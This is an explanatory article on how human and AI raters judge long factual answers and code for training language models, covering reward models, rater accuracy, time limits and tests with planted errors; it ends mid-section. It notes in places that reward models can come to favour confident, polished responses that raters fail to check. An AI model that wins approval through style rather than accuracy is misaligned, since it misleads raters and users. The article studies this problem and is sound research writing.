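# Human and AI annotators on long factual responses and complex code

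## What raters are asked to judge and how their labels are used

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. Each judgement is called a label. Developers use labels to train the next version of a model and to find out whether it has improved. The practice spread with a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) attributes much of ChatGPT's early success to RLHF.

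Companies recruit crowd raters without requiring subject expertise, and choose expert raters for their knowledge of a field such as medicine or software. Many labels now come from AI annotators, which are language models that judge responses in place of human raters or alongside them. Anyone who buys labels, or relies on a model trained on them, has reason to ask how often they are right. This is easy to check for a one-line answer but harder for a forty-sentence response or a long program, because errors can occur in many places and raters have limited time.

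### The labelling task

A rater sees a prompt (the user's request) and two responses, and labels one response as better. The two responses and the label form a preference pair, and a collection of these pairs is a preference dataset.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, along with the instructions its raters followed. Raters first set aside unsuitable prompts, such as requests for medical advice. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. They also ticked boxes such as "contains incorrect information" and justified the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Finally, they compared the two responses on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie,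 and gave their reasons in another sentence or two. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. Those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. Raters could use a search engine but not an AI tool.

Projects differ in what raters may consult and who the raters are. Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could use search engines and leading language models, under guidelines that varied with how objective the question was. For one dataset in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), two crowd raters and two experts labeled every pair.

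Raters' working conditions are less visible than their guidelines. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025), a Guardian report, draws on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google. One described the same routine of a prompt, two responses and a choice, with separate ratings for whether a response was true and whether it cited accurate sources. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for more skilled raters. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Ten disillusioned workers are a small sample, and Google's other contractors may operate differently, but the workers' description of the task closely matches the NVIDIA guidelines.

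*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for asking people to compare responses instead of writing good ones for the model to imitate. Judging is faster and cheaper than writing, and a written example carries no information about how one response compares with another. The paper likens the shift to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It also notes that some of what a model produces may be too difficult for a person to evaluate, which would limit the method.

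### Taste, fact and function

Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. The answer depends only on what readers like, so if two raters disagree, neither is mistaken, and the developer can only ask more people. But questions such as "Who is the president of the United States?" and "Does this program sort the list?" have answers that don't depend on what the rater thinks, so the rater's judgment is an estimate that can be wrong.

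Most prompts raise both sorts of question, and the rater has to combine the answers into one label. The NVIDIA guidelines offer "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of personal preference, and "much better" for differences such as an entirely correct answer against one with a major mistake. Raters should weigh errors by their effect, not their number. An answer that names the right winner of the Euro 2024 football final but gets the date and city wrong should be rated above one that names the wrong winner but places the match correctly. Wang and colleagues also searched the raters' written reasons for keywords. About 49% contained a word related to correctness, and about 49% a word related to clarity or format; for code the figures were 55% and 54%. Keyword counts are crude, but they suggest that raters mentioned presentation about as often as correctness.

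The better-written answer is usually also the more accurate one. The difficult cases are those where it isn't, as in this invented example. A user asks for a history of the Panama Canal, with dates, and gets two answers of forty sentences each. Answer A is better written. It moves easily from the failed French attempt to the American one and closes with a neat paragraph about modern shipping. But two of its sentences are false: one dates the canal's opening to 1916 instead of 1914, and the other dates Panama's full control to 1997 instead of the end of 1999. Answer B is stiff and repetitive, but every sentence in it is true. Since the user asked for dates, Answer B is the better response.

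Raters judging code can also prefer a polished but incorrect answer. Suppose a user asks for a program that takes a list of room bookings and merges those that overlap. Program A is short, with clear names and helpful comments. It sorts the bookings by start time and merges any two that overlap, using the end time of the second. It correctly merges bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 into one from 9 to 12. But if one booking lies inside another, such as 10 to 11 inside 9 to 17, Program A returns 9 to 11 and omits the booked hours from 11 to 17. Program B is longer and has poor variable names, but it uses the later of the two end times, so it works on every input. A rater who tests only partial overlaps will find that both programs work and that Program A is tidier. Under the NVIDIA guidelines for code, raters should also consider comments and coding style, so this rater could reasonably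 choose the broken program.

### From a label to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs on responses and fit a reward model, a second model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly.

The reward model rests on an equation from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

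P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

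To fit the scores, developers compute a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), for each pair in the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. Developers adjust the reward model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and the result as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

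Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the well-written Answer A in the canal example. A reward model that matches those labels exactly must satisfy sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.70, so Answer A scores higher by log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. This calculation doesn't include the year the canal opened. Accuracy affects the scores only through the raters' choices, so if the 70 raters missed the false dates, Answer A still scores higher. Other information from the raters may not help, because it can be discarded before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work recorded preferences on an eight-point scale but trained the reward model only on which answer each rater preferred.

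In the last step, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) discusses alongside RLHF, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods depend on accurate judgement, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues, and unreliable labels can reward responses that merely look good.

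Developers also use the same labels for evaluation. To find out whether a new model is better than the old one, a developer can show raters a response from each and count how often they prefer each one. Google told the Guardian that its raters' work is used for evaluation, as one of many measures of how well its systems perform, and does not directly affect its models. Wrong labels used this way don't change the model, but they mislead the developer about which model to release.

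### Accuracy, agreement and false approval

To test a rater, a developer needs items with known answers, meaning correct labels established independently of that rater. Suppose raters accept or reject each of 100 responses, of which 80 are correct and 20 contain an error. The figures below are invented.

| Annotator | Correct responses accepted (of 80) | Wrong responses accepted (of 20) | Accuracy | False approval rate | Agreement with Rater 1 |
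|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 78 | 14 | 84% | 70% | – |
| Rater 2 | 76 | 15 | 81% | 75% | 95% |
| Rater 3 | 68 | 4 | 84% | 20% | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 92% |

Accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that match the known answers. Rater 1 accepts 78 correct responses and rejects 6 wrong ones, so 84 out of 100 labels are right. The false approval rate is the share of wrong responses that an annotator accepts, which is 14 out of 20 for Rater 1. Agreement is the share of responses that two annotators label the same way, whether or not the labels are right.

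Raters 1 and 3 are equally accurate but make different errors, which a buyer of labels could not tell from the accuracy column alone. Rater 1 accepts 14 flawed responses, while Rater 3 accepts only four but rejects 12 sound ones. Someone who accepted every response without reading it would still be 80% accurate, because 80% of the responses are sound.

Agreement is the easiest of these figures to collect because it needs no known answers, but it can mislead for the same reason. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 95 responses, and on 14 of those both approved an error. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for their dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but they had already removed outlying labels and the pairs on which raters differed widely. Shared mistakes would also raise the figure, for example if two raters both believed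 the canal opened in 1916. Raters can also agree because of pressure. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed met to reach consensus, and one worker told Bansal that in these meetings "the more domineering of the two bullied the other".

For preference pairs, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the annotator picks the response that the known answer marks as better, and guessing scores 50%. Some papers call this figure agreement with the ground truth. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) use that term in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* and note that it means the same thing as accuracy. A choice between two responses does not reveal false approvals because, as Lambert observes, the chosen response is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. To count false approvals, a developer needs a separate verdict on each response, such as the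 box for incorrect information. In the canal example, a rater who picks Answer B for its plain tone has labelled the pair correctly but may still have believed every date in Answer A.

### AI annotators

An AI annotator gets the same material as a rater, with the instructions written into its prompt, and returns a choice or a set of scores. In *TaP* (2025), a method for building preference datasets automatically, several language models score two responses on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, all weighted equally, and the response with the higher overall score becomes the preferred one. An annotator could therefore notice the false dates in Answer A, score it one point lower for correctness but two points higher for clarity, and still label it the preferred response.

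The most obvious reason to use a model for labeling is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI annotator costs less than one cent. If those prices apply to each label, three labels for every comparison in the NVIDIA dataset would cost at least $121,000 from people and under $1,300 from a model. Speed and scale matter too. A typical contract for human labels delivers them in weekly batches over about six weeks, which is too slow for a developer who wants to compare several versions of a model in an afternoon. Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

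Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise means scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out when several raters judge the same pair. Bias means repeating the same mistake, which collecting more labels from the same model will not fix. Human raters can share a bias too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and if most raters do this, adding another rater will not correct the error. Findeis and colleagues identify long factual responses and advanced code as material that both AI annotators and many human raters struggle to label reliably.

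## Why long factual answers and complex code are hard to check, and how to budget the time

### How many sentences fit into a time slot

To check a factual answer properly, a rater has to look up its claims one by one. The crowd raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* checked an average of 25.2 sentences an hour. At that speed, a forty-sentence answer takes about 95 minutes, and a rater with only ten minutes can check four sentences and has to trust the rest.

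Suppose two of the forty sentences are false, as in Answer A on the Panama Canal, and the rater checks four at random. The rater skips the first false sentence with probability 36/40. If that happens, 35 of the other 39 sentences are also unchecked, so the rater skips the second false sentence with probability 35/39. The chance that the rater checks at least one of the two is 1 − (36 × 35)/(40 × 39), or about 19%.

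The same reasoning works for any answer. If it has n sentences, f of them false, and the rater checks c at random, then

P(rater checks at least one false sentence) = 1 − C(n − f, c) / C(n, c)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With a single false sentence the formula reduces to c/n, which for four sentences out of forty is 10%.

A rater who looks up a false sentence may still not recognise it as false, for example because the source is wrong too. If raters recognise a share r of the false sentences they check, multiplying the chance of checking at least one by r gives a good estimate for small samples. With r at 50%, an invented figure, 19% becomes about 10%. In larger samples, the rater is more likely to check both false sentences and so get a second chance to recognise an error. The last column of the table uses the exact formula for two errors, r × P(checks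 one) + (1 − (1 − r)²) × P(checks both). The wages are for one rater at $16 an hour, GlobalLogic's starting rate for generalists.

| Sentences checked (of 40) | Time | Wages | Chance of checking a false sentence | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 minutes | $3 | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 24 minutes | $6 | 44% | 24% |
| 20 | 48 minutes | $13 | 76% | 44% |
| 30 | 71 minutes | $19 | 94% | 61% |
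| 40 | 95 minutes | $25 | 100% | 75% |

On these assumptions, even a rater who looks up every sentence misses both errors a quarter of the time. A preference pair doubles the work. Checking two answers of forty sentences each takes more than three hours, and a rater who splits ten minutes evenly between them can check two sentences in each. The rater then has about a 10% chance of checking at least one of the false dates in Answer A.

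Real raters can go straight to the sentences that look doubtful instead of picking at random, which helps if they doubt the right ones. They also speed up as they get to know the material. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) timed freelancers who checked summaries of short stories against the stories, roughly clause by clause. The median time was 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds across all clauses. Those freelancers had the story in front of them, whereas a rater checking a history of the canal may need a new source for each claim. Still, 95 minutes is probably too high for an answer that one good source covers.

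### Short limits and tired raters

Few raters get close to 95 minutes. A 2023 Bloomberg investigation, cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, found that raters of Google's Bard chatbot (later renamed Gemini) sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer. At the speed above, that is enough time to check one sentence, and the GlobalLogic rater whose limit fell to 15 minutes could have checked six.

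A survey of 160 US data workers, reported in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, suggests that short time limits are common. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. The union campaigns for these workers, and respondents may be unusually dissatisfied, but their complaint about time matches what raters told the press.

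Many raters also have little job security. Business Standard (2025), drawing on a WIRED report, quotes a GlobalLogic employee as saying that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project were on contracts without benefits or paid leave. In April 2025, GlobalLogic workers published a letter asking for better pay and more secure jobs, according to The Nation (2025). People who could lose the work at any moment have little reason to overrun a time limit or admit that they couldn't finish a check. Some contractors get a model to do the work instead, so the buyer pays the human price for an AI annotator's label. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI this way.

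Longer time limits would not solve everything, because attention fades during a long check, even among experts. False sentences can also take more effort to check than true ones. A rater can stop searching once a source confirms a claim, but unless a source contradicts it outright, the rater has to keep searching until it seems safe to conclude that no support exists. Krishna and colleagues found that their freelancers had to search a story of about 5,000 words thoroughly before they could confidently mark a clause as wrong. A tired rater who gives up halfway has to guess, and may mark the claim either right or wrong.

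### Missing subject knowledge

A rater who knows the subject can pick out doubtful claims, judge which sources to trust and notice what an answer leaves out. A rater new to the subject can look up a date, but may not know that a drug dose is ten times too high, or even that it should be checked.

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic let raters skip prompts for which they lacked essential expertise, such as coding or mathematics. New rules then told raters to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", according to Android Authority, which cites a TechCrunch report. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Google may have changed the rule since.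 Laypeople often understand the style and layout of a response best, so under such a rule these can decide the overall label.

In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. That figure covers many kinds of data work, and a worker can know a subject without being trained for the task. Even a contractor who programs for a living may not know the particular library that a response uses.

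### Code has to run

Program A merges room bookings, and its wrong line looks reasonable. A careful reader might see the fault by thinking of a short booking inside a long one, but it is easier to find by running the program on such a case. The rater may first have to install the right version of the language and its libraries, prepare some data, and work out the correct output, which can use up a fifteen-minute slot before the first test.

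Sampling is also harder with code than with facts. A rater can check half the sentences in a history and know whether that half is true, but will learn little about whether a program works by reading half its lines, because one wrong line can spoil the output of all the others. Inputs are the natural thing to sample. If a share q of possible inputs triggers a fault, t random tests expose it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^t. Ten tests therefore have about a 40% chance of exposing a fault that affects 5% of inputs. But raters seldom choose tests at random. Someone who tries ten partial overlaps on Program A will see ten correct results, and ten more tests of the same kind won't expose its fault.

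### Style as a stand-in for checking

A rater who can't check a claim can still see how confidently it is worded. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors from crowd raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some of the 1,500 responses, they used the ordinary prompt alone. For the rest, they added a hidden instruction to write cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language.

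One group of crowd raters marked which of seven kinds of error were in each response, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another scored how assertive and how complex each response was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group reported an error. A factual error is a false statement about the world, and an inconsistency misrepresents something in the user's request.

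| Style of response | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and the gap widened with assertiveness. For factual errors, it grew from about 5 percentage points in cautious responses to 22 in assertive ones. The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive responses, where the crowd found the fewest, so a developer who relied on the crowd's marks would have picked the least accurate style as the most accurate.

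The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers knew their own hypothesis when they labelled the 300 responses. Each of the five styles had only about 60 responses, so the 24.6% is roughly 14 responses and the 12.5% is about six. The cautious instruction also changed more than the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals, which the table leaves out, rose from 3.5% to 24%. These changes could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in cautious responses, but not why the crowd found more. Complex language did not significantly change how often the crowd reported factual errors, which was 5.1% for simply worded responses and 4.4% for complex ones.

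Lack of time may have contributed. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of responses and report median earnings of more than £13 an hour, which implies that raters typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it does not show whether assertive wording would mislead raters less if they had half an hour.

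An earlier part of the same study, with 900 responses, suggests that raters form an overall impression first and let it affect how they score the details. The researchers sometimes swapped in a response to a different prompt. Raters scored these mismatched responses lower than the alternative more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the mismatched responses as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Buyers often use obvious mistakes like these as attention checks, but a rater can evidently pass them and still miss most of the factual errors.

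Factual errors and inconsistencies also affected the overall scores less than one might expect. The researchers estimated that they lowered scores much less than refusing to answer, which had the largest effect. Assertiveness correlated strongly with quality (0.68), though this may partly be because better responses also sound more certain.

Larger collections of preferences show a similar pattern. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. They estimated that if two responses were otherwise alike, users would prefer the one with fewer severe errors 63% of the time. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, where 50% means that the errors made no difference. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the errors, and the researchers who reviewed a sample agreed with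 85% of its labels, so some of the errors that users ignored were probably not real errors.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) fitted a similar model to about 5,000 comparisons of long answers, many of them from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Coherence and completeness predicted people's choices best, and factual accuracy had only a moderate influence. An automatic tool scored accuracy, and noise in its scores could make accuracy look less important than it was. Both studies show what people prefer when they aren't required to check facts, and neither observed paid raters who were instructed to do so.

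People may also prefer a faulty programming answer because of its style. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues (2023) of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style.

### Marking errors that aren't there

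Raters can also report too many errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) recruited 124 crowd raters to check 496 short promotional lines that a language model had written from longer hotel descriptions. The raters marked any passage that contradicted the description, took something out of context or added information that wasn't there. Each rater checked eight lines, plus two attention checks with an obvious mistake, such as a view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

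The researchers had run three pilots and chosen native English speakers whose previous clients had approved over 90% of their work. They paid £8 an hour, with a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing both attention checks. Only 24% of the raters passed. Specialists from the hotel-booking company Trivago then inspected 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. The whole exercise cost almost £800.

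False alarms were more common with the longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters marked information as an error when they couldn't find it quickly, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. This would be the tired rater's guess in the opposite direction. The task may have encouraged it, since people asked to highlight mistakes probably expect to find some. The sample was small, at sixty passages, and raters can disagree about promotional language. The researchers did not count "a local gem" as an error, for instance, but a strict rater might.

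Misses and false alarms can cancel out in a total. If raters overlook ten errors and invent ten others, their error count is correct even though some of their marks are in the wrong places. A developer might not notice this when using the marks to compare two models, but would when using them to correct individual responses.

### Planning the work

Lambert puts the price of a piece of human preference data at $1 to $10, which gives a sense of how much checking buyers normally get. At $16 an hour, $10 pays for about 37 minutes of work, enough to check 16 sentences, even if the contractor keeps nothing. Checking every sentence in two forty-sentence answers would cost about $51 in wages for one rater and $152 for three.

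The most direct improvement is to ask for a verdict on each small unit instead of the whole response. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that, of the 44 in which people had evaluated such summaries, 37 had collected only overall judgements. In their own experiment, three freelancers judged each of 120 summaries. The researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, had each piece marked as supported or unsupported, and used the supported share as the score. On a 100-point scale, the average spread between raters (the standard deviation) fell from 14.0 points with overall ratings to 7.8 with the smaller units. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so a buyer who only needs a ranking may not need the finer method. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, but each verdict refers to a particular claim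 that someone else can check. A full check takes time, and the freelancers, who earned $15 to $20 an hour, sometimes ran over the estimate by half an hour to an hour.

For code, the small unit is a required behaviour. A list of these for the booking program might cover separate bookings, partial overlaps, one booking inside another, and an empty calendar. A competent programmer has to write the list, but can then use it to check both programs in the pair.

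Checking a random part of the response takes less time. Krishna and colleagues found that checking half of the units ranked summaries in almost the same order as checking all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order), although the spread between raters grew by 30 to 40%. They warn that this may work less well when a summary contains very few errors, and the table at the start of the section shows why. If two sentences in a forty-sentence answer are false, a random half of the answer has a 24% chance of containing neither. Sampling therefore suits a developer who wants to compare two models over hundreds of responses better than one who needs a correct label for every pair.

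Sampling works better if raters check different sentences. Three raters who check the same four sentences have a 19% chance of covering an error. If each checks a different four, they cover twelve and the chance rises to 52%, for the same wages. However, the buyer can no longer compare several verdicts on one sentence, which is one way to catch a careless rater.

Raters can also start with the claims that matter most. The user who asked about the Panama Canal wanted dates. If 12 of the 40 sentences in Answer A contain dates, and both false sentences are among them, checking four of those 12 in the same ten minutes gives a 58% chance of reaching an error. If the errors are elsewhere, the chance is zero. Someone also has to decide what matters, and Krishna and colleagues note that this varies between fields and readers. The hotel study illustrates how much time this approach could save. Schmidtová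 and colleagues judged that only two of the 60 marked passages posed a high risk to the business, such as a customer asking for compensation.

Buyers who need more certainty have to pay for longer slots. If two of a response's forty sentences are false, a rater must look up 27 sentences to have a 90% chance of checking at least one of the false ones, which takes 64 minutes and costs about $17. If only one is false, the rater must look up 36, which takes 86 minutes and costs $23. Breaks and shorter sessions may help with fatigue but add to the schedule. Highlighting the relevant passages in a source is a less promising way to save time. In a test by Krishna and colleagues, freelancers were 93% accurate and took 41 seconds per clause without highlights, compared with 92% and 48 seconds with automatic highlights.

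Some changes take only a few minutes. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores reflected errors more closely when the raters had looked for specific errors first, so a form can put the error questions before the quality score. A second rater can catch false alarms by checking only the passages the first rater marked, but this won't catch errors the first rater missed.

Specialists cost the most. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison of job advertisements from December 2026, found that typical rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. If a specialist needed the full 95 minutes to check a forty-sentence answer, the wages would be between $38 and $476. Specialists are more likely to recognise an error and are better at choosing what to check, but they still have to look up a date they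 don't remember. A buyer could therefore give the dates and names to crowd raters and pay the specialist only for claims that need judgement. Ten such sentences, at 2.4 minutes each, would cost about $119 even at the highest rate.

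## Testing annotators with planted errors and known answers

More time and better-qualified raters should reduce the number of missed errors, but the finished labels don't show how many were missed. To find out, a buyer can slip in responses with known errors and count how many the annotators catch. This test works for both human and AI annotators.

### How to plant and score errors

The first step is to list mistakes that models really make, because a rater who catches absurd errors may still miss plausible ones. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of reports by AI research tools and listed 22 kinds of error in how the tools collected, analysed or generalised from evidence. They then altered genuine sentences to introduce these kinds of error. One altered sentence swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance, crediting each with the other's finding. Another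 raised the frequency of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third, from a report on language learning, changed persistence from one of several factors linked to listening scores to the main one.

Someone then has to verify that each altered sentence is false. This takes much less time than an open-ended check because the verifier knows where to look, but they also have to check the original sentence. If an answer already misdates the opening of the Panama Canal to 1916, a tester who changes the year to 1914 corrects the error. If the tester plants a wrong year but another paragraph still gives the right one, a rater can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about the canal. With code, the tester can write a check that the original program passes and the altered one fails, such as one that tries a short booking inside a long one.

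The test also needs items that are known to be correct, or an annotator could get full marks by rejecting everything. These should be about as hard to check as the false ones. Both kinds go into ordinary batches, in the same format as everything else. If the hidden items are false far more often than ordinary items, annotators may notice and become more suspicious than in normal work.

Preference pairs are harder to build. If the tester plants an error in the better of two responses, the correct choice depends on whether the error outweighs that response's other advantages. Pairing a response with a damaged copy of itself makes the correct choice clear, but the rater can find the error by comparing the two texts. Having the rater judge each response separately avoids both problems.

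The tester should score true and false items separately, because an overall accuracy figure depends on the mix. The margin of error for either score, at 95% confidence, is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of items of that kind. If raters accept 30 of 100 planted errors, the false approval rate is 30%, give or take 9 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 planted errors.

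This formula treats every label as independent, but a careless rater tends to get many labels wrong. To allow for this, the tester multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per rater and ρ measures how strongly results from the same rater are correlated. If ten raters each judge ten of the 100 errors and ρ is 0.1 (an invented value), the margin grows from 9 points to about 12.

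Researchers have tested code reviews with bugs that contractors inserted. They have also used planted errors to test AI checks of answers to LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Most studies do much less to check their raters. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written text. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring label quality, and 6% filtered out poor data. None used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many items a study needs, and the median sample was 170 items. Some researchers may have checked their raters without reporting it.

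### What agreement and confidence miss

About half of the papers with more than one annotator reported how much the annotators agreed, so agreement was used as evidence of quality much more often than known answers were. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that agreement is evidence that another annotator would give the same label (reliability), but not that the label is right (validity). For example, annotators can agree on a wrong label if they all interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way.

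A single rater can also be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer also meant emotional support. This rater would label the same items the same way again, so repetition would not reveal the misunderstanding, though an interview might.

Adding a second expert can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, a second annotator whose field differed even slightly from the topic often deferred to the first. For instance, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes on a report about language models that look up documents.

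Low agreement is more informative, because if a question has one right answer and two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The buyer still has to find out why they disagree. Harvey and colleagues distinguish simple error from ambiguous instructions, items that nobody could label from the information given, subjective questions, and differences that stem from who the annotators are. Extra training might fix simple error but wouldn't help with an item that lacks the necessary information.

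Self-reported confidence has a similar weakness. A rater who overlooks an error has no reason to feel unsure about the sentence that contains it. Confidence may help to rank items for a second look, but only known answers can show whether the confident labels are right. The experts in the DeepFact study reported high confidence in their labels but did poorly on the hidden claims.

### The DeepFact experiment

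Huang and colleagues tested whether specialists could check AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published as first author and reviewed papers in the relevant area. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive all of it.

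Each expert wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three AI research tools, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, produced reports on them. From each tool, the expert then picked the report they felt most confident about checking. The final test set had 15 reports, which at three per expert implies five experts.

A report could contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult one could take hours to check, so the researchers sampled about 40 sentences from each report. They favoured sentences central to the report's argument and sentences an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. For each one, the expert decided whether the scientific literature supported it, contradicted it or did not settle it. A sentence with one false part counted as false. A citation alone didn't count as support, since the cited paper might be outdated or disputed.

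About a quarter of the sentences were hidden test items. The false ones were altered sentences like those on antibiotic resistance, and the researchers verified every planted error themselves. The true ones were narrow claims with a citation, such as a particular statistic. A language model checked that the cited source supported each claim, and a person then confirmed it. When the researchers later revealed the hidden items and explained how they had made them, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels. This is reassuring, although agreeing with a label is easier than reaching it independently.

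Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were planted errors and the other 23 were true.

The experts got 87 claims right and 56 wrong. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at most 23 of the mistakes were rejections of true claims, and the experts accepted between 33 and 56 planted errors. Their false approval rate was therefore between 28% and 47%, and it was near the top of that range if they seldom rejected true claims.

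The same experts would probably score higher on ordinary claims. Suppose they correctly accepted 20 of the 23 true claims and so caught 67 of the 120 planted errors. Without the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If the experts judged true and false claims as accurately as before, they would label about 79% of claims in that mix correctly, while still accepting 44% of the false ones.

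With 143 claims, the margin of error on 60.8% is about 8 points. If five experts each judged about 29 hidden claims, and the results within each expert's work had a correlation of 0.05 (again an invented value), the margin would be about 12 points. That would put the upper end of the range at 73%, still well below 84%. But five doctoral students are too few to show how experts in general would perform, especially in fields such as medicine or law.

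### Experts as auditors of an AI verifier

Huang and colleagues then had the experts review disagreements between the current labels and those of an AI verifier, which labelled each claim and wrote out its evidence. For each disagreement, an expert compared the two justifications and accepted the verifier's label if its evidence was better. The next round started from the revised labels and used a stronger verifier. The experts did not know how good each verifier was, and the researchers warned them that both the AI's labels and their own contained mistakes.

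The first verifier used SmolAgents, an open-source framework in which one AI agent can send another to search the web. The next two used DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them, then asks detailed questions about each one. If it still lacks evidence, it searches again. The table shows accuracy on the hidden claims, the number of claims in the test set that needed an expert's attention, and each round's share of the experts' time.

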